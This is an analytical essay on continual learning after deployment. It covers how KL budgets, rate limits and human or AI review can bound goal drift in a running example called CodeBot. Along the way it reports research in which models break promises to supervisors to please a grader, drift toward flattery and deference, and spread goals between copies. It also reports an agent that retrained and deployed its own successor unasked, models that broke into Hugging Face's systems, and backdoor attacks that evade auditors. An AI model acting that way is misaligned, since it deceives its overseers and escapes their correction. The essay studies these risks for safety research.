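Højmark and colleagues, who work at Apollo Research and OpenAI, therefore changed what models believed by fine-tuning two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task at all costs and an OpenAI leadership that insists on honesty. The other copy's documents reversed the two preferences. No document showed a model acting on these preferences, so the copies had no such behaviour to imitate. The researchers used fine-tuning instead of stating the preferences in a prompt because a capable model might recognise such a prompt as a test.

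They applied this method to checkpoints from one reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3, a run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, but then could finish its coding task only by using it. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
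|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

When the models believed that the grader rewarded honesty, the late checkpoint kept its promise more often than the early one. A developer who tested the models only in that condition would have recorded an improvement.

The same happened with neutral choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 tests, four successive checkpoints increasingly sided with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership or EU law. The models' preferences changed comparatively little in conflicts that didn't involve the grader.

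This evidence comes from a single run of one model family, mostly on short coding tasks, and on two of the four main tests the rise was small and uncertain. The effect also doesn't seem to occur in every run. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the experiment with Olmo 3, an open model whose makers published checkpoints from before and after this kind of training, and did not find it. Which behavior the training rewards may matter more than the amount of training. A version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b that had learned to cheat on coding tests shifted its coding style towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original.

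A training run like o3's consists of many small updates, each of which reinforces whatever scores well. Online learning works the same way, with users' reactions as the score. A KL budget on ordinary prompts would limit a shift towards reward-seeking only to the extent that the shift changed the model's answers to those prompts.

### Which traits spread through many small updates

A trait can spread even if the reward never pays for it. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, show how with an equation that George Price developed for evolutionary biology. Let s be a score for how strongly a response shows some trait, and let ω be the response's new probability divided by its old one. Then one update changes the average level T of the trait by

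ΔT = Cov(ω, s),

where the covariance is over the old model's responses. The trait spreads if responses that show it tend to be the ones that gain probability, whatever the reason.

Suppose half of CodeBot's answers work, and that 30% of the working answers flatter the user, compared with 10% of the others. Flattery then appears in 20% of all answers. An update multiplies the probability of every working answer by 1.1 and of every other answer by 0.9. Flattery rises to 21%, although nobody rewarded it. If such updates continue until every answer works, flattery stops rising at 30%, because all answers then earn the same reward. It could rise further if users rewarded flattery directly.

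In the equation, a cap on how much ω varies limits how far any trait can change in one update, because a covariance can't be larger than the product of the two standard deviations. In this example those are 0.1 for ω and 0.4 for s, so a trait with that spread can change by at most four percentage points. But when successive updates favour the same trait, the changes add up.

Soubki and colleagues tested this on a small Qwen model that answered arithmetic questions with four options. Each prompt included a user's suggested answer, and the reward depended only on whether the model's own answer was correct. They varied how often the suggestion was right, then measured how often the model followed wrong suggestions after 100 updates. When the training suggestions were right at least half the time, the model followed nearly every wrong one. When they were right 25% of the time or less, which is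 no better than chance, it ignored them. The reward was accurate in every run, but in some runs the model could often earn it by deferring to the user.

How fast a behaviour spreads also depends on how common it is at the start. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) found that a behaviour's frequency before reinforcement learning, combined with its advantage under the reward, predicted its later course better than the frequency alone. In its formula, a behaviour found in a fraction p of answers gains weight in proportion to p times its average advantage. If the behaviour scores a constant amount more than the alternatives, the gain is proportional to p(1 − p), which is tiny while the behaviour is rare. If such a behaviour rose from 1% of answers to 50%, about 88% of that time would pass before it reached 10%. Monitoring could show almost no change for months, followed by a rapid rise.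 Halving the size of the updates doubles the length of both phases but doesn't change the outcome.

Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research developed a related framework, Trait Selection Decomposition. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) presents it as a way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common, so that developers can address the cause. The framework predicts that, with a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as reward-seeking. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a toy model, in which enough variety in training makes reward-seeking dominate even if it starts very rare.

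Online learning is among the most varied kinds of training, because users bring a deployed model every sort of task. Suppose CodeBot receives 1,000 updates, ten from each of 100 kinds of task. Ten of them reinforce a trick that helps with one kind of task, but all 1,000 reinforce the habit of working out what the person judging the answer wants. The prediction still needs testing on deployed models. If it is right, the drift that accumulates most reliably is also the kind that ordinary tests are worst at detecting.

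### Three routes to a changed goal

*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* describes three ways a deployed model's goals could change, and the limits deal with them differently.

#### Incentives in everyday tasks

Before release, a developer can remove training tasks that reward bad behaviour. After release, the model learns from whatever work people give it, and some of that work rewards bad behaviour. The essay compares this with people who become less honest about their time when they bill by the hour, or more manipulative when they work in sales. It also cites an experiment in which an agent learned to help a simulated student with homework while avoiding obvious signs of AI use. Nobody can yet predict reliably what goals would result. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) studied more than 100 sequences of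 training tasks because the field lacked a principled account of how an agent's training history shapes its behaviour in new environments.

This route steadily pushes the model in one direction for as long as the model does the job. A rate limit only slows the resulting drift, while a fixed distance bound stops it, at least in the situations where the developer measures the distance. Such a bound handles this case better than any other.

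#### Reflection that reorganises values

A model that reasons about its own objectives may replace several of them with one simpler principle. Richard Ngo, whom the essay quotes, calls this value systematization and gives the example of people who start with ordinary moral intuitions and become utilitarians. A conflict between two goals or a new theory about something the model values could trigger this. Until recently, a model's conclusions disappeared at the end of the conversation, but a model that keeps learning can save them. According to the essay, it is less certain that such reflection would extend to a model's highest goals, since an agent might question only its strategies.

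Reflection could change a goal suddenly. Suppose helpfulness and caution conflict in one request in 500, and the vetted CodeBot chooses each half the time. After reflecting, it concludes that helpfulness comes first and chooses it in 95% of those requests. The divergence is 0.49 nats on the affected requests but just under 0.001 nats averaged over all requests. A cap of 0.001 nats per update would therefore allow the whole change in a single update, without even slowing it, and most budgets for average divergence would allow it too. A separate limit for requests in which the two values conflict would catch it. If CodeBot stores its conclusion in a note, a limit on the weights has no effect, and the developer has to compare CodeBot running with its notes to the vetted checkpoint running without them.

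#### Spread between instances

If many instances (running copies) of a model share a memory or the same weight updates, a goal that one acquires can spread to the rest. Alex Mallen, cited in the same essay, argues that goals involving long-term influence are especially likely to spread this way, because an instance with such a goal has a reason to shape what later instances learn. Copying is even easier when everything an agent has learned is stored in text files, because the agent can simply copy the files. The routes can also combine, for example if an instance picks up a bad habit at work, turns it into a general goal by reflecting on it, and passes the goal on.

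The average behavior of a group of instances can also change without any instance being updated. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) models the copies of an agent as a population in which copies that take the rewarded action survive and the others disappear. Suppose each customer has a separate copy of CodeBot, and the copies' rates of complying with a borderline request are spread evenly between 5% and 15%. If customers stop using the stricter half, the average rate among the remaining copies is 12.5%, up from 10% for the whole group.

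A cap on weight updates doesn't limit this kind of selection or the notes in a shared memory, though a developer could separately limit how fast new notes reach other instances. A fixed bound on distance from the vetted checkpoint works better, because if every copy, together with its notes, stays within that bound on a given kind of request, then any mixture of those copies does too. This protection fails if the developer starts new copies from the most popular survivors and anchors them there, because the anchor then moves.

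### Inspection, character and corrective training

Defenders of gradual updates can reply that people can inspect small changes. A small update is easier to trace to its causes, and if the model stores what it learns as text, a monitor may notice a worrying goal before that goal causes harm. But a single update may change behaviour too little to detect, so the developer has to look at the total. Price's equation helps because changes in a trait's average level add up exactly, whereas KL divergences do not. When Soubki and colleagues added up their estimates over 100 updates, the totals came within 0.033 of the measured changes in how often models followed wrong suggestions, on a scale where 1 means always. Their method explains past changes but does not forecast new ones. It also needs a score for the trait, so somebody has to suspect the trait first.

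Another reply is that a model with a strong enough character will resist drift. Some evidence for this comes from OpenAI. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues replaced 5% of a model's usual reinforcement learning data with conversations that rewarded traits such as truthfulness, caution and openness to correction. The model scored higher than one given the same amount of ordinary training on 44 of 53 independent alignment tests, and its average score across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points higher. The improvement was statistically significant on 30 tests, and the decline was significant on three. When all the added conversations concerned health, the model still improved on 17 tests unrelated to health.

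The researchers then trained models to give inaccurate or unsafe medical answers. The model with the added traits kept better alignment scores than the comparison model, and its scores fell less. This supports the view that character can slow a harmful change, but it doesn't establish that character would withstand thousands of updates in the same direction. Jagadeesh and colleagues say that isolating the sources of the effect needs more work.

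A developer can also continue alignment training after release. Safety training normally comes near the end of training, so little later training can weaken it, but online learning removes that advantage. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* suggests giving the model a small amount of character training before each day's redeployment, and retraining it quickly when it misjudges a new situation. It adds that a method that teaches new skills well on the job may not teach alignment as well.

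Whether alignment training stops the drift depends on how its push changes as the model moves away from its checkpoint. In the one-dimensional example, feedback pushes the model 0.02 further away at every step. Alignment training that always pushes back by 0.015 leaves a drift of 5 after 1,000 steps, compared with 20 without it. Training that pushes back harder the further the model has moved stops the drift, as a fixed anchor does. Keeping alignment data at a constant share of the training data may have an effect between these two, because the training has more to correct when the model misbehaves more often. The standard of good behaviour must also stay fixed, and it can drift with the model if the current model writes or grades the alignment examples.

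Soubki and colleagues suggest a more targeted correction, which subtracts a penalty from the reward in proportion to the unwanted trait. If users' approval gives compliance an advantage of 0.2, a penalty of 0.15 slows the spread of compliance and one of 0.25 reverses it.

Reward-seeking weakens both kinds of correction. Højmark and colleagues argue that alignment training may teach a reward-seeker only what the grader rewards in particular situations, without changing its underlying aim. They cite preliminary evidence that one form of alignment training carried over less well to new situations when the model was more aware of its graders. Adding training situations in which the grader and the developer disagree doesn't reliably help either, because a model that predicts the grader correctly still gets full reward.

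### When the limits prevent a change

A fixed bound prevents goal change if it covers the situations in which a bad goal would show and testers know how the vetted checkpoint behaves in them. Suppose testers have established that the vetted checkpoint of CodeBot misbehaves in at most 0.1% of its answers in each kind of situation that matters, and the developer limits the updated model's divergence from that checkpoint to 0.01 nats in each of them. Then no series of updates, however long or biased, can raise the rate of misbehaviour above about 0.8% in any of them. This guarantee is about the model's behaviour, which is enough when a goal is defined by behaviour.

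Sorting situations into kinds covers only the situations somebody has thought of. To cover the rest, a developer could run the vetted checkpoint alongside the updated model and add up the divergence between the two as the updated model writes each answer. Once the total reached the budget, the checkpoint would finish the answer. This would keep every answer within the budget, even in situations nobody had tested. It would also require running a second model for every request and would give no protection where the checkpoint itself behaves badly.

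A rate limit on its own only slows goal change, as does an anchor that moves without a full review or alignment training that is weaker than the pressure against it. With any of these, a lasting bias in the feedback eventually takes the model as far as it would have gone without them. A fixed KL penalty stops the drift when rewards have a limited range, but the goal may already have changed by then.

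Bounded updates neither prevent nor slow a goal change that the measurements don't detect. Suppose CodeBot has been honest for its developer's sake and starts being honest for the grader's sake instead. Its answers may stay the same as long as the grader rewards honesty, and a tighter budget or a slower schedule would make no difference.

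## Whether human review can keep pace

Limits that slow drift without stopping it can still protect users if people notice a harmful change, find its cause and correct it before the model drifts too far. Whether they have time depends on how fast the model changes and how long these steps take.

### The review-time condition

Let s be the KL divergence between one version and the next, τ the time between updates, and H the divergence from the vetted checkpoint at which the model becomes harmful. When every update pushes in the same direction, the total grows with the square of the number of updates, so after a time T it is about s · (T/τ)². It stays below H as long as

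time to notice + time to understand + time to correct < τ · √(H/s).

Suppose CodeBot's developer releases an update every five hours, as Cursor can, and each version is 0.001 nats from the one before. If a review takes 14 days, 67 updates reach users in the meantime. If they all change the model in the same direction, it ends up about 67² × 0.001, or 4.5, nats from where it was when the review began. To keep that distance under 1 nat, the developer has to finish the review within 31 updates, or about six and a half days.

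| Time until correction | Updates released | Total divergence, one direction (nats) | Average total, random directions (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 4 | 0.02 | 0.004 |
| 2.5 days | 12 | 0.14 | 0.01 |
| 6.5 days | 31 | 0.96 | 0.03 |
| 14 days | 67 | 4.5 | 0.07 |
| 28 days | 134 | 18 | 0.13 |

Updating half as often doubles the time available. Halving the divergence of each update extends it by only 41%, because of the square root.

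The 1-nat limit is an example, and it is far too high for some behaviour. Updates of this size can raise CodeBot's compliance with the borderline request from 10% to about 72% in six and a half days. If the developer regards 30% as harmful, people have only two and a half days to complete the whole review process.

The time available for review runs from the first harmful update, which usually comes before the review starts. If reviewers take a snapshot, spend 14 days on it and then take the next, the review covering an update made just after a snapshot starts 14 days later and ends 14 days after that. To keep total drift under 1 nat on this schedule, each review could take at most just over three days. Earlier drift also shortens the time available. If reviewers last approved a CodeBot that was already 0.25 nats from the vetted checkpoint, further updates in the same direction would bring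 it to 1 nat in 3.3 days.

In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative essay that introduced CodeBot, Barez writes that an evaluation of a learning model has a "half-life", and asks evaluators to report how long their results stay valid. The right-hand side of the condition is one way to calculate that period. But when drift is steady, the measured change grows more slowly at first than the term "half-life" suggests. Halfway through the six and a half days, CodeBot has moved only a quarter of a nat, so a check at that point could be falsely reassuring.

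Some recent expert reviews of AI companies have taken about this long, or longer. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes two. In March 2026, one employee of the evaluation organisation METR spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several previously unknown weaknesses. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its models had broken into Hugging Face's systems. They could not query the model involved, and there was so much material that they left a substantial part of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. Neither team was reviewing model updates, but a developer releasing an update every five hours would have released 100 during the first review and 28 during the second.

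### When more time would not help

If reviewers cannot see the drift, no update rate is slow enough for them to catch it. Barez hopes that evaluators will be able to look inside the model for early signs of drift, because the mechanisms behind refusal may decay while the model still passes its behavioural tests. If evaluators knew which 50 internal features produced refusals, they could check those features after every batch of updates. Barez acknowledges that the tools for this don't exist yet.

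The condition also assumes that harm builds up gradually. Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, cite an attack in which ten training examples made a model answer arbitrary harmful questions. Any review after release would be too slow for such an update, so the developer has to catch it beforehand. Ordinary learning could also cause sudden changes, if it is as unpredictable as Pacchiardi and colleagues think it might be.

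Some updates may never reach the reviewers. In Irregular's *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems* (2026), a coding agent with a routine software-maintenance task fine-tuned the model that powered both the application and future instances of the agent, then deployed the new version. Nobody had told it to train or replace anything. A developer who counted only scheduled releases would have missed the change. The experiments also showed that such training can remove learned refusals.

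Reviewers also need a standard that stays the same. People who examine a model every month may start to judge it by what they saw last month. Suppose CodeBot's compliance starts at 10% and rises by three percentage points a month, and reviewers object when it is more than eight points above what they consider normal. If their idea of normal stays at 10%, they object in the third month. If it moves halfway towards the current model after each review, the gap they see levels off at six points, so they never object, even though compliance reaches 46% after a year. It would help if reviewers compared answers from the current model and the vetted checkpoint without knowing which is which, or if some reviewers had not seen the recent versions.

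People must still be able to correct a model, and a rollback cannot undo everything the model has done. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* points out that a model that learns after deployment could also learn about the latest safeguards and monitoring systems, and become better at evading them. In that case, the later people began correcting the model, the longer it would take.

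### Many copies that learn separately

If each customer's copy of CodeBot learns separately, review work grows with the number of copies. With N copies, M reviewers and w days of work per copy, one round of review takes N · w / M days. For 1,000 copies that need two days each, 310 reviewers working every day would take about six and a half days.

Testing one copy thoroughly before release is a poor substitute for reviewing deployed copies, because each copy meets different users and tasks. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* cites Alex Mallen's point that evaluators may be able to invent a memory as large as one an agent builds up in deployment, but would find it much harder to imitate the causal chains that form over months. Reviewers would therefore need to examine the deployed copies themselves, including what each has learned.

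Reviewers could examine a sample. Suppose ten of the 1,000 copies have become harmful. If reviewers choose 100 copies at random, they have a 65% chance of including at least one of the ten, but on average they miss nine. They would do better to start with the copies that have moved furthest from the vetted checkpoint or drawn complaints. Finding even one harmful copy is valuable if it reveals a cause that many copies share, such as a flaw in the reward. If all customers shared a single model, reviewers would have only one model to check at a time, but any fault they missed would reach every customer.

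### Pausing, sampling and slowing down

Pausing learning is the most reliable way to prevent drift during a review. A developer could let CodeBot learn for six and a half days, freeze it for a 14-day review and then resume, so that it spent about a third of its time learning. All the feedback collected during the review would come from the frozen version, so it would match the current model only for the first update after learning resumed.

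Anthropic is experimenting with a waiting period of the same length, 14 days, to limit how fast AI improves AI. The wait is a shorter version of a legal limit proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). According to *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), that limit would bar companies from using a significantly more capable model to improve future models during that model's first 60 to 90 days. Lifland's modelling suggests that a 14-day wait, if kept up as AI research speeds up, would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks, and a wait of 60 to 90 days by about two months. Such a wait gives people time to examine a model before it influences its successors. It is harder to apply to a model that changes every five hours, because 67 newer versions would be waiting by the time the first was cleared after 14 days.

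Reviewing only some versions works well for catching gradual drift in a single model. If reviewers examine every tenth version, they will find changes from the nine they skipped, because each version inherits earlier changes. They will notice those changes about two days later than if they reviewed every version. This approach works badly for sudden harm, because a dangerous version could be in use throughout those two days.

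A developer can also set the update rate to match the time that review takes. If review takes 14 days and the limit is 1 nat, updates of 0.001 nats must be at least 11 hours apart. If 14-day reviews run back to back, an update may wait 28 days, so the interval rises to about 22 hours. To keep the five-hour interval with a 14-day process, the developer would have to cut each update to about 0.0002 nats. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) applies the same principle to the whole industry, arguing that companies should slow gains in capability so that risk prevention has time to keep up.

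### AI reviewers

AI reviewers could check every update within hours. Egler and colleagues tested this with an auditing agent based on Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model. The agent could read the training data, question the model before and after fine-tuning, and run a benchmark of 330 harmful prompts. It could also adapt the prompts to a suspected attack, for example by writing them in a secret code the model had learned from the training data. It then gave each fine-tuned model a risk score from 0 to 10.

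The researchers used eight attacks whose training examples passed content filters, and five harmless datasets. The agent audited each resulting model 20 times. The table shows how many audits of the attacked models caught the attack at two alarm settings, one allowing no false alarms and one allowing a 1% false alarm rate.

| What the auditor could use | No false alarms | 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
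| Standard benchmark | 0.6% | 19.4% |
| Training data | 18.1% | 23.1% |
| Training data, both models and adapted benchmark | 45.3% | 47.7% |
| All of these, plus summaries of the data and the ability to run code | 6.2% | 56.2% |

The standard benchmark did poorly because many of the attacked models misbehaved only when given the right trigger or code. Giving the agent more tools did not always help, because they also led it to give some harmless models high scores. The 1% rate is very uncertain because it reflects a single false alarm in only 100 audits of harmless models.

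If the false-alarm rate held, checking all of CodeBot's 1,752 updates a year would produce about 18 false alarms, which staff could easily investigate. Checking 1,000 separate copies would produce 48 a day. The best setup also missed 44% of attacks, which is more worrying than the false alarms.

Online learning can also cause unintended drift, which this test mostly did not cover. Egler and colleagues say that subtle, unintended losses of safety remain hard to detect. Some of the high scores for harmless data reflected real weaknesses that fine-tuning had accidentally introduced. The study counted these scores as errors, but the developer of an online learner would want to know about the weaknesses.

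The agent also assumed that the original model was harmless and looked only for what fine-tuning had changed, so a developer should give it the vetted checkpoint for comparison rather than yesterday's CodeBot. A fine-tuning service receives the whole dataset at once, but an attacker can spread harmful training data across many of an online learner's updates, so the agent would have to examine the data from those updates together.

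Current models are probably better auditors than Claude Sonnet 4, but the models they check have changed too. Developers now typically use one frontier agent to monitor another by reviewing its actions and written reasoning, according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). In pre-release tests, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found that many of the properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than they had expected (*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, 2026).

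*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* recommends keeping a trusted monitor's weights fixed and hiding its scores from the learner, so the learner doesn't train against them. A frozen monitor does not get used to gradual changes as people might, but the learner may eventually become much more capable than the monitor. The essay also suggests skipping learning on any response the monitor rejects, and predicts that this would reduce capability only slightly.

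### Keeping the fast learner inside the company

A slow review matters less to customers if they never receive an unreviewed version. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* considers it plausible that AI companies will keep models with unbounded updates mostly internal and give outside access only to highly trusted partners working on difficult research. Everyone else would get snapshots, released as often as the company could test them thoroughly. With a 14-day review, customers' CodeBot would be 67 updates behind the internal version, but testers would have examined the same weights that customers use. This arrangement assumes that open-source competitors don't push companies to release their fast-learning models, and that regulators accept a large gap between internal and public models.

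The main objection is that this moves the risk inside the company. Charnock and colleagues point out that AI companies increasingly use their most capable models for safety-critical work and to automate their own research. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face's systems were in internal testing at the time. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warns that risks now emerge earlier, during development. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the British Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists controls on internal deployment and training among the gaps in regulation. The essay leaves open whether the risk from continual learners would arise mainly inside companies or outside them.

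The review-time condition applies to the internal model too. It has fewer users, and many are experts who might notice odd behaviour sooner. But an agent with access to training code could do serious damage after much less drift, and it could alter its own successor, as Irregular's agent did.

Charnock and colleagues want independent evaluators to work inside AI companies continuously, with roughly the access that employees have. The evaluators would examine how the company monitors its agents, what the agents may do and whether the models are aligned, and would publish a detailed report at least every quarter. A quarterly report would cover more than 430 updates if a model updated every five hours, so protection would have to come mainly from the evaluators' daily work and their ability to take urgent concerns to the company's board. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to hosting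 such evaluators, and Amodei writes that Anthropic has begun working with them.

In a passage that Lifland quotes, Amodei also says the law should require a risk assessment whenever a company starts to train or internally deploy a new frontier model. Before this rule could apply to a model that changes every five hours, somebody would have to decide how much the model must change to count as new.

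## What tight limits cost, and the pressure to loosen them

A cap on how far a model may move restricts useful and harmful changes of the same size equally. Suppose CodeBot currently fixes one kind of bug in 1% of attempts. A KL budget of 0.154 nats, which keeps its compliance with the borderline request at or below 30%, would also keep its success on that bug at or below about 10%. Learning to fix the bug 90% of the time takes 3.8 nats. Complying with every borderline request takes only 2.3 nats, so a budget large enough for the bug fix would also allow full compliance. New skills use up a budget quickly because the reference model almost never shows them. The developer has to give up some learning or some protection, unless the limit treats the two kinds of change differently.

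### Reasoning models trained without an anchor

The best evidence of the drawbacks of tight limits comes from training before release. In OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), people rated an early assistant highest with a moderate anchor (a KL coefficient of about 0.01 to 0.02) and poorly when the coefficient was 0 or 2.

Reasoning models are different because they learn to write out thousands of words of working before they answer. In March 2025, *DAPO*, a report from ByteDance and university partners, dropped the KL penalty because restricting change seemed unnecessary for a model that can end up far from its starting point. A program checked the final answers to the mathematics problems, so there was also no reward model to exploit. Mistral dropped the penalty for its first reasoning model too. According to *Magistral* (2025), the model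 diverged substantially even with the penalty, and the benefit did not justify the computation needed to run a second copy of the model to calculate the penalty.

In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with a weak anchor, setting the KL coefficient to 0.001 and replacing the reference with the latest version of the model every 400 steps. The model scored 47% on the 2024 AIME. DAPO's model, which started from a Qwen model of the same size, scored 50% after half as many steps, but the two runs differ in too many ways to show how the anchor affected the score. *DAPO* attributes its improvement over a standard method, which scored 30%, to five other changes and gives no figure for the effect of removing the KL penalty.

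One of those five changes loosened a different limit. If a token has a 1% probability, PPO's usual clipping removes any further gain from raising it above 1.2% in one round. DAPO raised this ceiling to 1.28%. If the token's probability rose by the maximum every round, it would go from 1% to 50% in 16 rounds instead of 22. Raising the ceiling added two points to the AIME score, and Mistral adopted a similar change.

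The survey *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that several other projects also trained without the penalty and got strong results. Light-R1 and Logic-RL kept it and also reported substantial gains. In the survey's clearest measurement, Skywork-OR1's developers tested the penalty on a 7-billion-parameter model. The divergence soon fell almost to zero and the AIME score levelled off, so they left the penalty out. NVIDIA's ProRL had a similar problem, but its developers reset the anchor instead of removing the penalty.

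Developers still disagree about how strong the KL penalty should be and whether to use one at all. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports that different subjects need penalties of different strengths, and that in mathematics a weak penalty or none "can yield improved performance", but it gives no figures. Cursor kept a KL penalty for its coding model, according to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), which does not name the reference model. Scores rose throughout that training, so the penalty did not prevent improvement, though they might have risen faster without it. *Aryabhata 2* (2026), which describes a model for science and mathematics problems, dropped the penalty because the two GPUs used for training could not hold both the model and its reference. *Frontier Learning* (2026) used no penalty in shorter runs but a very small one, 0.0001, in runs of 500 steps, to keep them stable.

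### What training lost without the penalty

*APO* (2025) compared training with and without the penalty in a model that reads images as well as text. Without the penalty, the model did better on visual mathematics problems for most of the run, but its score then began to fall while the penalized model's kept rising. The paper attributes this decline to forgetting. The penalized model also did better on general tests throughout. A team that looked only at the early mathematics scores would have dropped the penalty without seeing the later decline or the weaker general results.

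A weak penalty can also make reward hacking more likely. In *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025), models trained with a small KL coefficient tended to give minimal answers, sometimes with no reasoning, that still earned a reward. The training method, GRPO, reinforces answers that score above the average for a group of answers to the same problem. In this study it also averaged over each answer in a way that favoured short ones, so the weak penalty was only part of the cause.

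*A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) found that increasing the penalty lowered mathematics scores. But when the training data came from slightly outdated versions of the model, training was unstable without a penalty, and two of the four ways of applying one kept it stable. This matters for online learning because users always give feedback on a version that is at least slightly out of date.

*Target Policy Optimization* (2026) penalized the model for moving away from the version that had just produced its training data, which limited how fast it could change. When the reward arrived only at the end of a task, removing this penalty made errors increase during training. The result is evidence for limiting individual updates, but it doesn't show whether an anchor to a vetted checkpoint would have helped.

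### How far this carries over to learning after release

None of these developers removed a safety limit from a model in use. They could test the finished model before releasing it and go back to an earlier checkpoint if its scores fell. A model that learns online is never finished, and its users may receive the next version within hours. For such a model, the late decline that *APO* found would therefore matter more than the early gain.

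The reward also differs. A program can check the answer to a mathematics problem, but CodeBot's reward comes from users, some of whom want malware. *DAPO* contrasts reasoning training with training on human feedback, which aims to align a model without moving it too far from where it started. By that reasoning, a model that learns from users' approval should keep its anchor.

Some of the pressure to loosen limits also applies after deployment, because a deployed model that learns a difficult new skill has to move far from its reference. The penalty also takes a similar amount of computing, unless the developer uses adapters. Researchers already omit the KL penalty in some simulations of deployment. In *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026) trained agents without it on a stream of tasks. They measured how often the agents succeeded and how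 they worked, including how often they checked their answers, but one cannot tell from these measures whether the agents also became less safe.

Setting different limits for different kinds of task could reduce the conflict. DeepSeek trains reasoning, agent tasks and human alignment in a single stage, so it can use a different penalty for each subject. CodeBot's developer could similarly allow 5 nats on ordinary programming and 0.01 on requests that the vetted checkpoint usually refuses. Requests for exploits would be hard to classify, because writing exploits takes the same skills as legitimate security work.

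*FG-ExPO* (2026) varies the penalty by difficulty instead, loosening the anchor on batches of problems that the model mostly gets wrong and tightening it on easy ones. This lets the model change more where it has most to learn. The method would be a poor choice for CodeBot, because if users' approval counts as success, refusals that annoy users would count as failures, and the anchor would be loosest where CodeBot most needs it.

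### The case for continued learning

Some researchers think freezing a deployed model is a greater mistake than letting it change. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026) argue in *Position: Deployed Reinforcement Learning should be Continual* that a deployed system should keep learning if its world is too complex for it to have learned the best behaviour beforehand and it still receives a reward that measures how well it is doing. They accept that other systems can stay fixed, such as a checkers program that has nothing left to learn because it has provably solved the game.

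They describe four ways the world can change after release: the system's own actions alter it, outside conditions shift, people's wants change, and situations arise that training didn't cover. All four also cause problems for a fixed anchor. If a software library changes, the vetted CodeBot's advice about it becomes wrong, but the penalty still pulls the updated model towards that advice. If the developer adopts a stricter safety policy, the anchor pulls the model towards the old one.

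One example is Cursor Tab, which suggests a programmer's next edit and handles more than 400 million requests a day. Cursor releases a new version at least every two hours. Learning from users reduced the number of suggestions shown by 21% and raised the acceptance rate by 28%. For the same number of requests, users would accept only about 1% more suggestions in total (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). The main improvement was that users saw fewer unwanted suggestions.

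Lyft's system for matching drivers with riders has learned from completed matches since 2021. It let drivers complete millions of extra rides a year and raised annual revenue by more than $30 million. Lyft's researchers remarked that "trusting an algorithm that can update itself is difficult". Before releasing the system worldwide, Lyft ran extensive experiments that switched between it and the old one.

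These gains from learning in use are real, but both systems do one narrow job. However far Lyft's system drifts, the worst it can do is assign drivers badly. A general assistant can drift in many more ways, and its users may reward some of them. The argument of Behdin and colleagues also supports learning that never stops, but such learning can still have limits. A developer can keep training a model indefinitely within a KL budget, as long as somebody reviews the reference when changes in the world make it outdated.

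### When weight updates beat notes

The harm from a tight limit on weight changes depends on how much a model could learn without them. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* concludes that methods based only on prompts were insufficient in most of its settings. In its hardest test, models used companies' annual reports to predict whether the companies' share prices would rise or fall over the next 30 days. The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on the reports one year at a time, from 2015 to 2020, then tested each version on past and future years.

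Self-distillation, which updates the weights while keeping the model close to its previous version, gradually raised accuracy on future years to about 62%, while both prompt-based methods got worse. GEPA, the method that rewrites the prompt, had collected general advice about financial analysis that did not help with new reports. The useful signal was a faint pattern across many reports, which would be hard to express in a note.

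Updating the weights was not enough by itself, though. Reinforcement learning also got worse on this task, because a noisy reward often reinforced the wrong answer. But it was the best weight-update method for learning recently changed facts, where the feedback was clear.

Mirtaheri and colleagues found that weight updates played a smaller role. They gave a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model 109 tasks in four environments and scored it on each task before it could learn from that task. Some versions kept records of earlier successful attempts in the prompt, some trained an adapter with GRPO, and some did both. The table shows each version's success rate, using the prompt policy with the highest average.

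| Environment | No learning | Prompt only | Weights only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing issues in a code library | 13.4% | 33.4% | 21.8% | 37.6% |
| Managing files through apps | 57.7% | 78.2% | 61.3% | 74.5% |
| Measuring in a simulated laboratory | 15.6% | 53.2% | 31.8% | 58.1% |
| Repairing database queries | 28.5% | 32.7% | 33.1% | 36.3% |
| Average | 28.8% | 49.4% | 37.0% | 51.6% |

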